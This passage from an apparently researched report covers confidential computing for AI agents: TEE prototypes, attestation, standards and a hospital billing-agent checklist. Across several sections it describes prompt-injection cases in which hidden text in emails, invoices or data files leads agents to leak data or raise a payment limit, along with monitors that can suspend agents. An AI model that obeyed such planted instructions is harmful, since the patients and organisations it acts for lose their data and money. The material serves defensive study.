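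A better reason to think these attacks are rare is that easier ones exist. SparLeak takes hours of preparation and a place on the victim's GPU, while EchoLeak took one email, so most criminals will choose the email. That argument is weaker for a government that wants one particular organisation's data and can compel the cloud provider to help.

### How many companies use it

Supporters of confidential computing often cite a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, in which 75% of organisations were adopting the technology. Forough and colleagues report that 18% used it in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The survey covered more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries, so roughly 110 of them had it in production. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that sell the technology, announced the results.

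The survey's wording limits its results more than its sponsorship does. An organisation counts as adopting if it's testing confidential computing on anything, such as a payroll database. The 18% figure doesn't measure the share of a company's work that runs in TEEs, or how many companies protect an AI agent this way. Miller's figure for OpenRouter, which measures actual AI use, is at most 0.5%. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of hospitals or banks, and its figure leaves out Apple's and Meta's users. Still, the gap between the survey's figures and OpenRouter's suggests that most of the 75% are far from running their agents on confidential GPUs.

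## Prototypes that place an agent's components in trusted execution environments

Most confidential AI services protect a single exchange with a model, but an agent has more parts. Forough and colleagues divide an agent into input, planning, memory, tool use and coordination with other agents. A TEE protects some of these parts better than others.

### What a TEE protects in each part

Input is everything the agent reads, including the user's message, retrieved documents and replies from tools. A TEE hides this text from the operator, apart from what side channels reveal, but doesn't filter out malicious instructions hidden in it. Data can also leave the trust boundary at this stage, for example in a web search query.

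During planning, the model decides what the agent does next. If the model runs on a confidential GPU, the operator can't read its weights or the agent's standing instructions, and an attestation report can identify the model. But the report doesn't show whether someone poisoned the model before the hardware measured it. If the agent calls a model at another company, it sends the whole prompt outside its trusted boundary in every round.

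An agent's memory includes the KV cache, past conversations and often a vector store, which is a database that finds documents with similar meanings. A TEE protects whatever is in the machine's memory from the operator and, less completely, from co-tenants. Long-term memory has to be stored on disk, where encryption hides it but doesn't stop the operator from restoring an old copy. If a patient withdraws consent on Tuesday and the operator restores Monday's copy, the agent would act as if the patient still consented. Forough and colleagues found no deployed confidential computing framework that protects long-term vector stores.

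When the agent calls a tool, a TEE stops the operator from reading the clinic's booking password or altering the call before it leaves the TEE. The call must then leave the TEE to reach the tool.

Agents in separate TEEs can check each other's attestation reports and then coordinate over encrypted channels. The operator can't read or forge their messages, though it can still see which agents communicate and when.

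### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine with a confidential H100. They found that giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine was impractical for large numbers of agents, because each machine took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server.

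AMD's processors allow several privilege levels inside such a machine. Omega gives the highest level to a small monitor, the next to the management software, and the lowest to the agents and the language model. Agents have no network access of their own, so they must send every call to a tool or another agent through the management software, which checks it against a written policy and either forwards it or returns an error.

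The clinic could use a policy like this:

allow = (tool is "book") and (patient is 4417) and (earlier bookings = 0).

If a hidden instruction tells the agent to make a booking for patient 4418, the second condition fails and Omega blocks the call. If the instruction only changes the date, all three conditions hold and Omega allows the call. The policy limits the damage a misled agent can do, but it can't detect that the agent was misled.

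Omega also speeds up attestation by reusing earlier results. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, for a total of 25.5 seconds. For each request, Omega keeps these results and adds only the new input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Twenty requests would need about 30 seconds of checking, instead of 514 if every check were repeated each time.

The platform's report covers the Diffie-Hellman value that Omega uses to set up the connection, so a relay attacker would have to extract the matching private value. The researchers also used Tamarin, a program similar to ProVerif, to prove that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system computed that result for that request. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's reports, so its guarantee would not hold if an attacker stole an attestation key.

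In a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Omega completed each round 5–20% faster than a setup with one confidential virtual machine per agent. It was 36% slower on average than ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the operator. Omega used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential virtual machines needed.

The security test covered five kinds of attack, such as tricking the agent into emailing private data or buying an item twice. Malicious text succeeded 90–100% of the time without policies and never with them, although one defence relied on the user to reject a suspicious money transfer. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each attack they tested, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that a clinic could write rules for attacks it hasn't thought of. The largest model's rate of correct tool calls also fell from 99% of prompts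 normally to 81% when it had read malicious text and the policies were on.

These policies would block the same calls on an ordinary server. Running them in a TEE also stops the operator from switching them off or reading the data they protect.

The researchers tested the Omega prototype without the hardware privilege levels or the trusted startup process, which is a major gap. They estimated that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to running time, which seems plausible. Nobody has yet shown that agents sharing the machine can't break into one another. Omega also doesn't defend against side-channel or physical attacks.

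### AgenTEE: separate machines on one device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to put the agent's software, the model and each outside app in separate confidential virtual machines.

In this setting, users trust their own devices, but the companies that supply the model, the agent and the apps don't trust the device or one another. Each company wants to protect its secrets, such as model weights, instructions or passwords.

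A company first loads a public program into its virtual machine. The virtual machine then connects to the company and sends an attestation report, which the company checks before supplying the secret material. The virtual machines also check one another before exchanging data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. The user's messages still pass through an ordinary app, so a compromised operating system could read them.

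No chips with this Arm technology were on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small circuit board. They ran a chatbot and a trip planner with models of up to about one billion parameters. Complete queries were at most 5.15% slower in separate confidential machines than in ordinary processes. The queries took between about one and a half and eight minutes, so the result is a poor guide to speed on a modern phone. The tests covered only the exchange between agent and model, without outside apps. The researchers didn't attempt any attacks, so the evidence for the prototype's security is still limited to its design.

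### AttestMCP: certificates for tools

An agent's tools often run on someone else's server, outside the agent's TEE. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports three weaknesses in version 1.0. A tool server could claim any ability without proof, send text to the model labelled as the user's, and influence the agent's calls to other servers.

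The AttestMCP extension gives each server a signed certificate that lists what it may do. Every message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a random number, so an attacker can't alter or resend it. Prompts from a server carry a label with their origin, and data can pass between servers only with the user's permission.

Across 847 test attacks on three models from 2024, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the software had stored the certificate.

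The improvement may be smaller than reported. For attacks that spread between servers, Maloyan and Namiot report a success rate of 8.7% with AttestMCP, which by default asks the user before data crosses from one server to another. But in their separate comparison of isolation settings, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time when the user was asked. The 8.7% rate in that comparison came from a strict setting that blocked all such transfers and let agents complete only 61.8% of their tasks. They also assumed that users read each permission request carefully, but many would probably start clicking "Allow" out of habit.

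AttestMCP's certificates identify the publisher of a tool server, based on checks such as who owns a web domain or a software account. Forough and colleagues list AttestMCP as backed by a TEE, but despite its name it doesn't use hardware attestation. The certificates don't identify the program the server is running, so an operator could alter the program and keep using the same certificate. Requiring a hardware report from the server would close this gap, but MCP has no standard way to do this.

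Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious text in content from legitimate servers. The clinic's booking system could have a valid certificate and still return a patient's note containing a hidden instruction.

### Which goals the prototypes cover

Forough and colleagues compare seven systems against nine security goals. Besides Omega and AttestMCP, they include CAEC, the shared-memory design that AgenTEE uses, and four others:

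- TEESlice keeps the sensitive layers of a model in a CPU's TEE and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU.
- CMIF runs a model's first layer in a TEE on the user's side and replaces sensitive words with similar ones.
- TEECHAT runs a chat model in a confidential virtual machine.
- BlockA2A keeps an audit record of agents' actions on a blockchain.

| Security goal | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
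| Keep inputs private | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice |
| Keep the model private | TEESlice, TEECHAT, Omega | CMIF |
| Run the expected program | TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
| Keep memory private | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |
| Protect tool calls from tampering | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Confirm who sent a message | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Trace where results came from | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
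| Reject old or repeated evidence | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Resist side channels | None | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |

None of the seven fully covers side-channel resistance, and Omega's partial mark looks too high, since its designers exclude side channels. Full coverage means only that a system has a mechanism aimed at the goal, whether or not that mechanism has survived attack. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on partial shielding of the kind TEESlice uses. It recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes, because the attacked scheme reused secret values to save time.

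Combining the systems wouldn't easily fill the gaps. CAEC is the only one with the top rating for memory, but it needs Arm hardware. Omega runs on AMD processors, which encrypt each virtual machine with a separate key, so CAEC's shared memory wouldn't work on them without hardware changes.

### Why attesting three agents isn't enough

Suppose a patient authorises a claim of up to €120 for a treatment. The patient's agent sends the claim to the hospital's agent, which confirms the treatment and forwards the claim to the insurer's agent for payment. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built this chain with made-up health data. They didn't use TEEs, but the same failure could occur if every agent ran in one:

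1. The patient's agent writes an authorisation with a €120 limit and adds an authentication code, which it computes with a key that all three agents share.
2. The hospital's agent verifies the code and the attestation report from the patient's agent. Both are genuine.
3. The hospital's agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to raise the limit to €9,000. It changes the limit, computes a new code and signs the request with its own key.
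4. The insurer's agent checks the hospital agent's report, signature and code. They are all valid, so it accepts the €9,000 limit.

The researchers made the hospital's agent malicious for the experiment instead of misleading it with an invoice. The agent raised the limit from €120 to €9,000, and the request passed every check. A valid code proved only that someone with the shared key had written the authorisation. Attestation wouldn't have caught the change, because a misled agent still runs the expected program.

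The patient could prevent this by signing the limit with a key that the other agents don't have. Each agent should also be able to narrow the permission but never widen it:

insurer's permission ⊆ hospital's permission ⊆ patient's permission.

A €9,000 limit would then fail because it exceeds €120, but the prototype had no such rule. In a separate test, Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent an extra permission to approve reimbursements. The software that checked the chain compared only the agents' names and order, so it accepted the extra permission. The prototype rejected the other 14 attacks in the main test.

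*Bounded Agents*, released in August 2026, also distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing authority at each step. One proposed remedy, *AGENTCAP* (2026), uses signed permission tokens. An agent can pass on only a token with narrower permissions than the one it received, and the verifier checks every token back to the original.

Narrower permissions still can't show that a claim is honest, so the hospital's agent could confirm a €115 treatment that never happened. If the patient's permission limits each claim but not the total, 75 claims of €120 would also add up to €9,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems.

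The patient also has to rely on other agents' checks. The patient's agent may verify the hospital's agent but never see the insurer's report. If the hospital's agent accepts outdated firmware, the patient's data could reach a server that the patient would have rejected. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining attestation across a chain of agents while tracking permissions, freshness and withdrawn approvals.

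### The case for confidential agents

In *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2026), who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, argues that whoever controls an ordinary server can steal the secret key an agent uses to authorise actions. The thief can then do anything the owner authorised the agent to do, which might include charging a company credit card. The thief could also change the agent's instructions or the results it returns.

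Even within a company, a system administrator can gain the finance director's authority, which they shouldn't have, by taking over the server that runs the director's agent. Bursell argues that without confidential computing, every agent with significant powers would need a separate server under its owner's control.

Autonomy makes the problem worse because no person checks each step. Martinez makes this point for the Consortium in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, but goes too far in calling the infrastructure "irrelevant to the trust model", because an operator can still trace memory pages or attach an interposer.

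A more careful version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone has abused their access. In a talk at the Consortium's 2026 summit, Mishra said that cloud providers have strong controls and that there is no evidence of routine abuse. But regulators have begun to ask about the access, whether or not anyone uses it.

Microsoft's own use of confidential computing is some of the better evidence for this side. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the company has moved payment processing and access-token signing into it to protect its data from its own infrastructure. Microsoft also sells the technology, but it presumably wouldn't put such important systems on it just for marketing.

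### The case that the main danger is misleading text

Critics consider a different adversary, an outsider who can write something the agent will read. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on a shared research computer. An attacker hides an instruction in a data file, and the agent follows it using its owner's valid credentials, sending private data to a language model through its normal encrypted connection. A TEE would not prevent this, even though it would protect the agent's memory throughout and the attestation report would be correct.

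This weakness, which EchoLeak also exploited, is hard to remove because language models don't reliably separate instructions from other text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 attacks in which a GPT-4 agent followed malicious text about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the review also finds that later defences reduce the risk without eliminating it.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, because an agent that follows text from an untrusted source does so with the user's authority. Omega limits this by enforcing its policies outside the model.

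Li and colleagues propose a monitor that compares an agent's actions with declared limits on its files, tools, network connections and data use, and can suspend the agent if it breaks those limits. In their tests, the monitor detected all four kinds of attack, but checking the limits alone detected only 75%, and detecting the rest required patterns from known attacks.

The operator runs this monitor on every server and must be trusted, whereas Bursell wants to protect the agent from the operator. The two defences can also conflict, because a confidential virtual machine hides much of the agent's activity from a monitor on the host. To defend against both adversaries, the clinic would have to run the monitor inside the TEE and include it in the attestation report.

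Some supporters of confidential computing accept that agents need more than today's technology. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Challenges Progress in Confidential Computing* reports that speakers at the 2026 summit called for a new approach. Misleading text is probably the more urgent threat to the clinic, because anyone who can send a referral letter can try it, so limits on tools should come first. But on an ordinary server, an operator could remove those limits or copy the booking password, so a clinic that doesn't trust its operator also needs the TEE.

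## What security standards and checklists for agents require of hardware

None of the main security documents gives a complete list of hardware requirements for a hospital that wants to run an agent on rented GPUs. Government guidance concentrates on permissions and oversight, and the most detailed requirements for accelerators are in a draft for AI companies that fear theft by foreign states.

### What the documents cover

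The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the "Five Eyes" countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is general advice and is not binding.

The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code", which is one purpose of remote attestation, but they don't name any hardware for this. A software check that the operator runs on its own server might satisfy the wording, although it would give a customer little protection against that operator. The agencies also recommend isolating agents in "enclaves", by which they seem to mean separate parts of a network rather than TEEs.

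For threat modelling, the agencies refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes voluntary guidance for software developers. They warn that OWASP's 2025 list of risks focuses on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They also recommend its newer list for agentic applications.

The US standards body NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply and other organisations can adopt voluntarily. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans for five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project's name referred to AI until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order. By then, NIST had posted a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but neither of the agent overlays.

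NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November, with comments due by 18 December. It should give later standards a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set requirements that a hospital could follow.

*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of the AI security guide from the research organisation RAND, covers TEEs directly but has no legal force. It lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV and several cloud services, but no confidential GPU. It repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which attacks such as TEE.fail contradict. It also defines attestation broadly enough to include assurances about a model's fairness and performance, so a hospital that used this definition when asking for "attestation" might receive an audit document instead of a signed hardware report.

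The clearest warning about shared GPUs comes from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. Its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a reply to a government request for information, identifies shared accelerators as a route for attacks by other customers and by the provider. It recommends confidential accelerators on such machines but doesn't discuss side channels.

| Document | Audience | Legal force | TEEs | Attestation | Side channels | Shared accelerators |
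|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | None | Not mentioned | Recommended, without naming hardware | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST's agent overlays | Organisations that use agents | None yet | No overlay published | No overlay published | No overlay published | No overlay published |
| RAND's page on confidential computing | People choosing protections for AI systems | None | Recommended | Included, but loosely defined | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
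| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Companies developing the most advanced AI | None | Discussed, with their limits | Required | Listed as a threat | Assumes the company's own isolated facilities |

In *Securing the Agentic Future*, the Confidential Computing Consortium says it has asked the US government to define levels of assurance for confidential AI. A provider could then show that it is technically unable to read users' data. Without such levels, each customer has to decide what counts as adequate evidence.

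### How experts rank confidential computing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that experts consider confidential computing important but hard to advance. The researchers invited 30 people to initial interviews, held five, and drew up a list of possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

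Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance among 68 projects. The top three were a national strategy to deter theft of AI assets, sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, and frameworks for controlling how AI interacts with the outside world.

The exact position means little. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Confidential computing's average was 42.73, which is what it would get if four of 11 raters gave it a 5 and the other seven gave it a 4:

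(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.73.

If one more of those raters had given confidential computing a 5, its average would have been 50.9 and it would have ranked first; with one fewer 5, its average would have been 34.5 and it would have ranked tenth. The experts' agreement that confidential computing matters is more reliable, because their original ratings varied less for it than for most other projects.

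Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects that the paper tabulates. The formula is

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

If the average effort score were 50, confidential computing would score 42.73 / 50 = 0.85 with no existing efforts and 0.02 with 42. The low score may therefore partly reflect how many organisations already work on the technology. The score estimates the value of starting another project, not the value to a hospital of renting a confidential GPU.

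Some of the paper's authors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure before they assessed the paper.

The disclosure doesn't list confidential computing among the recommendations that might benefit these companies. But Irregular, under its former name, Pattern Labs, wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference.

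### What SL5 would require of an accelerator

For Security Level 5 (SL5), Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their March 2026 draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which already includes one for hardware-enforced separation. NIST's own agent overlays could apply that control to GPUs in the same way.

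| What the accelerator must do | State of commercial hardware |
|---|---|
| Prove its identity and firmware, and check other accelerators without trusting the host | NVIDIA's confidential GPUs sign attestation reports |
| Block the host from its memory under its own control | Blackwell depends on a TEE in the CPU |
| Run only signed code, including the individual operations of a model | Blackwell's code checks also depend on the CPU's TEE |
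| Encrypt data on links to other accelerators | Blackwell encrypts NVLink |
| Resist physical tampering with its cores and memory | Vendors exclude at least some physical attacks |

Current chips also lack anything like Ascend-CC's check on the whole sequence of tasks. A company could instead allow only fused kernels that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. It could do this without waiting for the chip manufacturer, but the engineering might be harder.

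New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers now. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. A hospital has far less influence over chip design than an AI company and can only choose from the hardware that cloud providers already rent out.

Some of the draft's protections also suit model weights better than patient records. For example, the draft limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. At 1 MB per second, copying 1 TB of weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives the company time to notice. A 5 KB patient record would leave in 5 milliseconds, so limiting the speed would hardly help the hospital, which needs to control where data goes.

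### A billing agent for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to process 400 insurance claims a day. The agent reads each patient's record, chooses billing codes, checks them with an outside tool and submits the claim with the insurer's credentials. It runs on GPUs that the hospital rents from a cloud provider.

The Five Eyes agencies would advise against this, because they recommend agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work. Ordinary software could probably process the routine claims, leaving the agent only those that require reading a doctor's notes. If the hospital still wants the agent, it can take these nine steps before sending any real records.

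### 1. Name the adversary

Each protection works against only some attackers, so the hospital has to decide whom it is defending against before it compares providers. These attackers might include a person who hides instructions in a document, another customer on the same hardware, an intruder who controls the host, and a rogue employee of the provider.

The provider should supply a written threat model that states whether it covers side channels and physical attacks. The hospital should also ask who runs the building and whether anyone can be alone with the servers. SL5 requires two authorised people in protected areas at all times, which would make it harder to fit an interposer unnoticed. A provider that rents out strangers' GPUs can't give a credible answer to these questions, so the hospital should rule it out.

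Even a good answer leaves the hospital dependent on the provider for physical security and exposed to government orders.

### 2. Choose exclusive GPUs

The *Behind Bars* experiments showed that a program in one MIG instance can obtain information about a language model running in another, so the billing agent should have a whole GPU to itself. NVIDIA's confidential mode already requires this.

Exclusive use of a GPU may cost less than it seems, because nobody needs claims processed within seconds. At €3 an hour, a whole GPU costs €2,160 for a 30-day month, and a seventh of one costs about €309. But if the hospital can process the day's claims in two hours each night, it needs a whole GPU for only 60 hours a month, which costs €180.

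The contract should guarantee that no other customer uses the GPU during the rental. If the agent needs several linked GPUs, the hospital should have all of them. The provider should also show that other customers can't see the GPU's power measurements, and explain how it clears memory and checks firmware between rentals. Some data may still leak through the server's shared main memory unless the hospital rents the whole machine. An exclusive GPU also doesn't stop the provider itself from spying.

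### 3. Verify the CPU and GPU together

As TEE.fail showed, a genuine GPU report can come from a different machine. The hospital's software should therefore accept a server only if every part of this rule holds:

accept = (CPU report valid) and (GPU report valid) and (both reports fresh) and (CPU report tied to this connection) and (processor on the approved list).

The attested software on the CPU should request the GPU's report itself, through its own encrypted session with that GPU. The approved list helps against diversion attacks, and tying the report to the connection stops relay attacks.

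Instead of relying on a provider's "verified" badge, the hospital should check the raw reports with software it controls. It should also ask for a trial with four servers that ought to fail:

- one that sends yesterday's report;
- one that uses a GPU report from another machine;
- one whose GPU is in developer mode;
- one whose CPU report isn't tied to any connection.

Verifying the hardware takes more work than it should. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that standards for proving that an accelerator belongs to the same protected system are incomplete, and that attested TLS protocols vary in quality. Gekker and colleagues also note that there is no common way to verify hardware from different vendors. An attacker who has stolen a genuine processor's attestation key can defeat even a careful check.

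### 4. Release keys only after verification

Once a server has the key to a patient's record, the hospital can't take back anything the server has read. A key broker holds the keys and sends them only to machines that pass the check. The hospital should run the broker itself or hire a company independent of the cloud provider to run it, so that the provider can't change the rules for releasing keys.

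The evidence here is a log of every key release and refusal, along with a list of the people who can change the policy. The hospital should encrypt each day's records with a separate key, so that a server that obtains one key could read only that day's 400 records instead of the year's 146,000.

Credentials need similar limits. The Five Eyes agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete. If the insurer issues only a permanent password, the hospital can keep it on its own small gateway server. The agent sends the completed claim to the gateway, which checks it, attaches the password and forwards it to the insurer. The rented server never holds the password, though a compromised agent could still send false claims through the gateway. The broker also can't detect a well-forged attestation report, so an attacker who produces one could still obtain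 that day's key.

### 5. Check firmware and memory protections

A valid report can describe a genuine machine running old firmware with known vulnerabilities. The hospital should set minimum versions for the CPU and GPU firmware and add them to the rule from step 3. It should also set a deadline for the provider to install security updates, such as 14 days.

The provider should state the exact GPU model and show that confidential mode is on and developer mode is off. For a card with GDDR memory, it should also show that error correction is active, because GPUBreach and similar attacks are much easier without it. If the agent uses several GPUs, the hospital should ask whether the links between them are encrypted. The server's management computer needs a separate check.

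A Blackwell GPU seems a better choice than an H100 if the provider offers one, because it encrypts more. But no update fixes the repeated ciphertext that TEE.fail exploits, and a firmware check can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported.

### 6. Limit what traffic reveals

Even when encrypted, a long record sent soon after an emergency admission could suggest which patient it concerns. The hospital can pad every record to the same size. If most records are between 2 and 30 KB, padding them to 32 KB brings 400 claims to only 12.8 MB. The few longer records would need a second packet or separate handling.

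The agent should return each answer all at once, because no user is waiting to read it token by token. Sending claims in a nightly batch also hides when each patient came in.

The hospital can test this itself by recording the encrypted traffic for two sets of invented patients, one with short, simple records and one with long, complicated ones. If someone who sees only the traffic can tell the two sets apart, the padding needs to be improved. The provider should also explain whether its tokenizer accesses memory in a fixed pattern, since network padding doesn't hide the tokenizer's activity from the operator. Some side channels will probably remain, and the insurer's replies may still vary in size.

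### 7. Keep authorisation outside the model

A model can mistake text in a patient's record for an instruction, so it shouldn't decide which claims it may submit. The Five Eyes agencies similarly want a system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They also recommend checking permissions on every request.

The agencies illustrate the danger with a procurement agent that receives broad access when an organisation installs it. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the authority to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

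The hospital's gateway could apply this rule:

allow = (treatment is in the appointment system) and (no earlier claim for it) and (amount ≤ €500) and (day's total ≤ €60,000).

A staff member would review anything that fails. If a hidden instruction raises a €300 claim to €3,000, the gateway stops it, but a claim raised to €450 passes. The hospital could reduce this risk by comparing each amount with its normal price for the treatment.

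Most of the evidence for this step must come from the hospital's own tests, in which staff plant false instructions in invented records. If the provider runs the policy software, the provider's attestation report should cover that software and its settings. A false claim that looks normal in every way may still get through.

### 8. Control data that leaves the TEE

The TEE can't protect a record after the agent sends it to an outside tool. The coding tool probably needs a description of the treatment and the patient's insurance plan, but not a name, address or date of birth. Software inside the TEE should remove whatever the tool doesn't need before the request leaves, and block connections to any destination that isn't on a short list of approved ones.

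The hospital should ask for a complete list of destinations, including those for logs, backups and crash reports. The tool's supplier should state how long it keeps requests and who can read them. If the supplier also claims to use a TEE, the hospital should verify the supplier's machine before sending it anything.

The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that many standard monitoring tools won't work, because they inspect a program's memory from outside. Software inside the TEE could produce the logs instead and encrypt them with the hospital's key, leaving out patients' details where possible.

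Removing a name doesn't always make a patient anonymous. If only one person in a small town received a rare treatment that week, the treatment code may be enough to identify them.

### 9. Plan for a revoked platform

Researchers may break a processor that passes every check today, so the hospital needs a way to quickly stop trusting it. The manufacturer might revoke the processor's certificates, but it may do nothing if it considers the attack outside its threat model, as Intel and AMD did with TEE.fail. The hospital therefore needs its own rule, such as to stop trusting the processor once someone publicly demonstrates key theft that affects it.

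Stopping new key releases isn't enough, because a running server already has its keys. The hospital should:

1. block the affected processors in the key broker;
2. end the running sessions and cancel their credentials;
3. use the broker's log to identify which records those servers received;
4. change the relevant encryption keys;
5. move the work to different hardware or have staff process the claims.

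If the agent has to pass a new check every hour and its credentials expire at the same time, a server that fails the next check loses access within an hour. The nightly schedule also simplifies updates, because the billing agent can finish one night's work and start afresh on an updated machine, while a long-running agent may need to transfer its encrypted memory to a new TEE.

The provider should name the replacement hardware, commit to a deadline for reporting security problems and take part in a practice shutdown. These steps cannot recover data that an attacker has already copied. An attacker could also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, so the Confidential Computing Consortium recommends post-quantum encryption. This seems worthwhile for patient records that remain sensitive for decades.

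### When a shorter list is enough

The hospital might also want an agent that answers visitors' questions about parking, opening hours and directions. It reads only the hospital's public web pages, has no credentials and can't change anything. This agent fits the Five Eyes advice much better and doesn't need most of the hardware checks.

| Step | What remains for the visitor agent |
|---|---|
| Name the adversary | Mainly someone who tries to make the agent give false or offensive answers |
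| Choose exclusive GPUs | A shared GPU is acceptable |
| Verify the CPU and GPU | Not needed |
| Release keys after verification | Not needed, because there are no secret records |
| Check firmware and memory | The provider's ordinary security updates, with error correction on |
| Limit what traffic reveals | Ordinary TLS |
| Keep authorisation outside the model | Read-only access to approved web pages |
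| Control data leaving the server | Short storage of visitors' questions, and no unnecessary outside tools |
| Plan for a revoked platform | A way to switch the agent off |

The agent can still give harmful answers, such as sending someone to the wrong entrance in an emergency. The hospital should regularly ask it questions with known answers and display the emergency number separately. Some visitors will also type in private details, even if the page asks them not to. The hospital can reduce the risk of exposing those details by deleting conversations quickly, but it can't promise that the operator never sees them.

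An agent that searches internal policies for staff falls in between. It may need a login and a private database, but ordinary cloud security is probably enough if the documents contain no patient information or passwords. The hospital should go through the full list again whenever an agent gains a new tool or data source. For example, if the visitor agent starts changing appointments, it will need access to patients' details and authority to act on them, so the hospital can no longer treat it as low-sensitivity.
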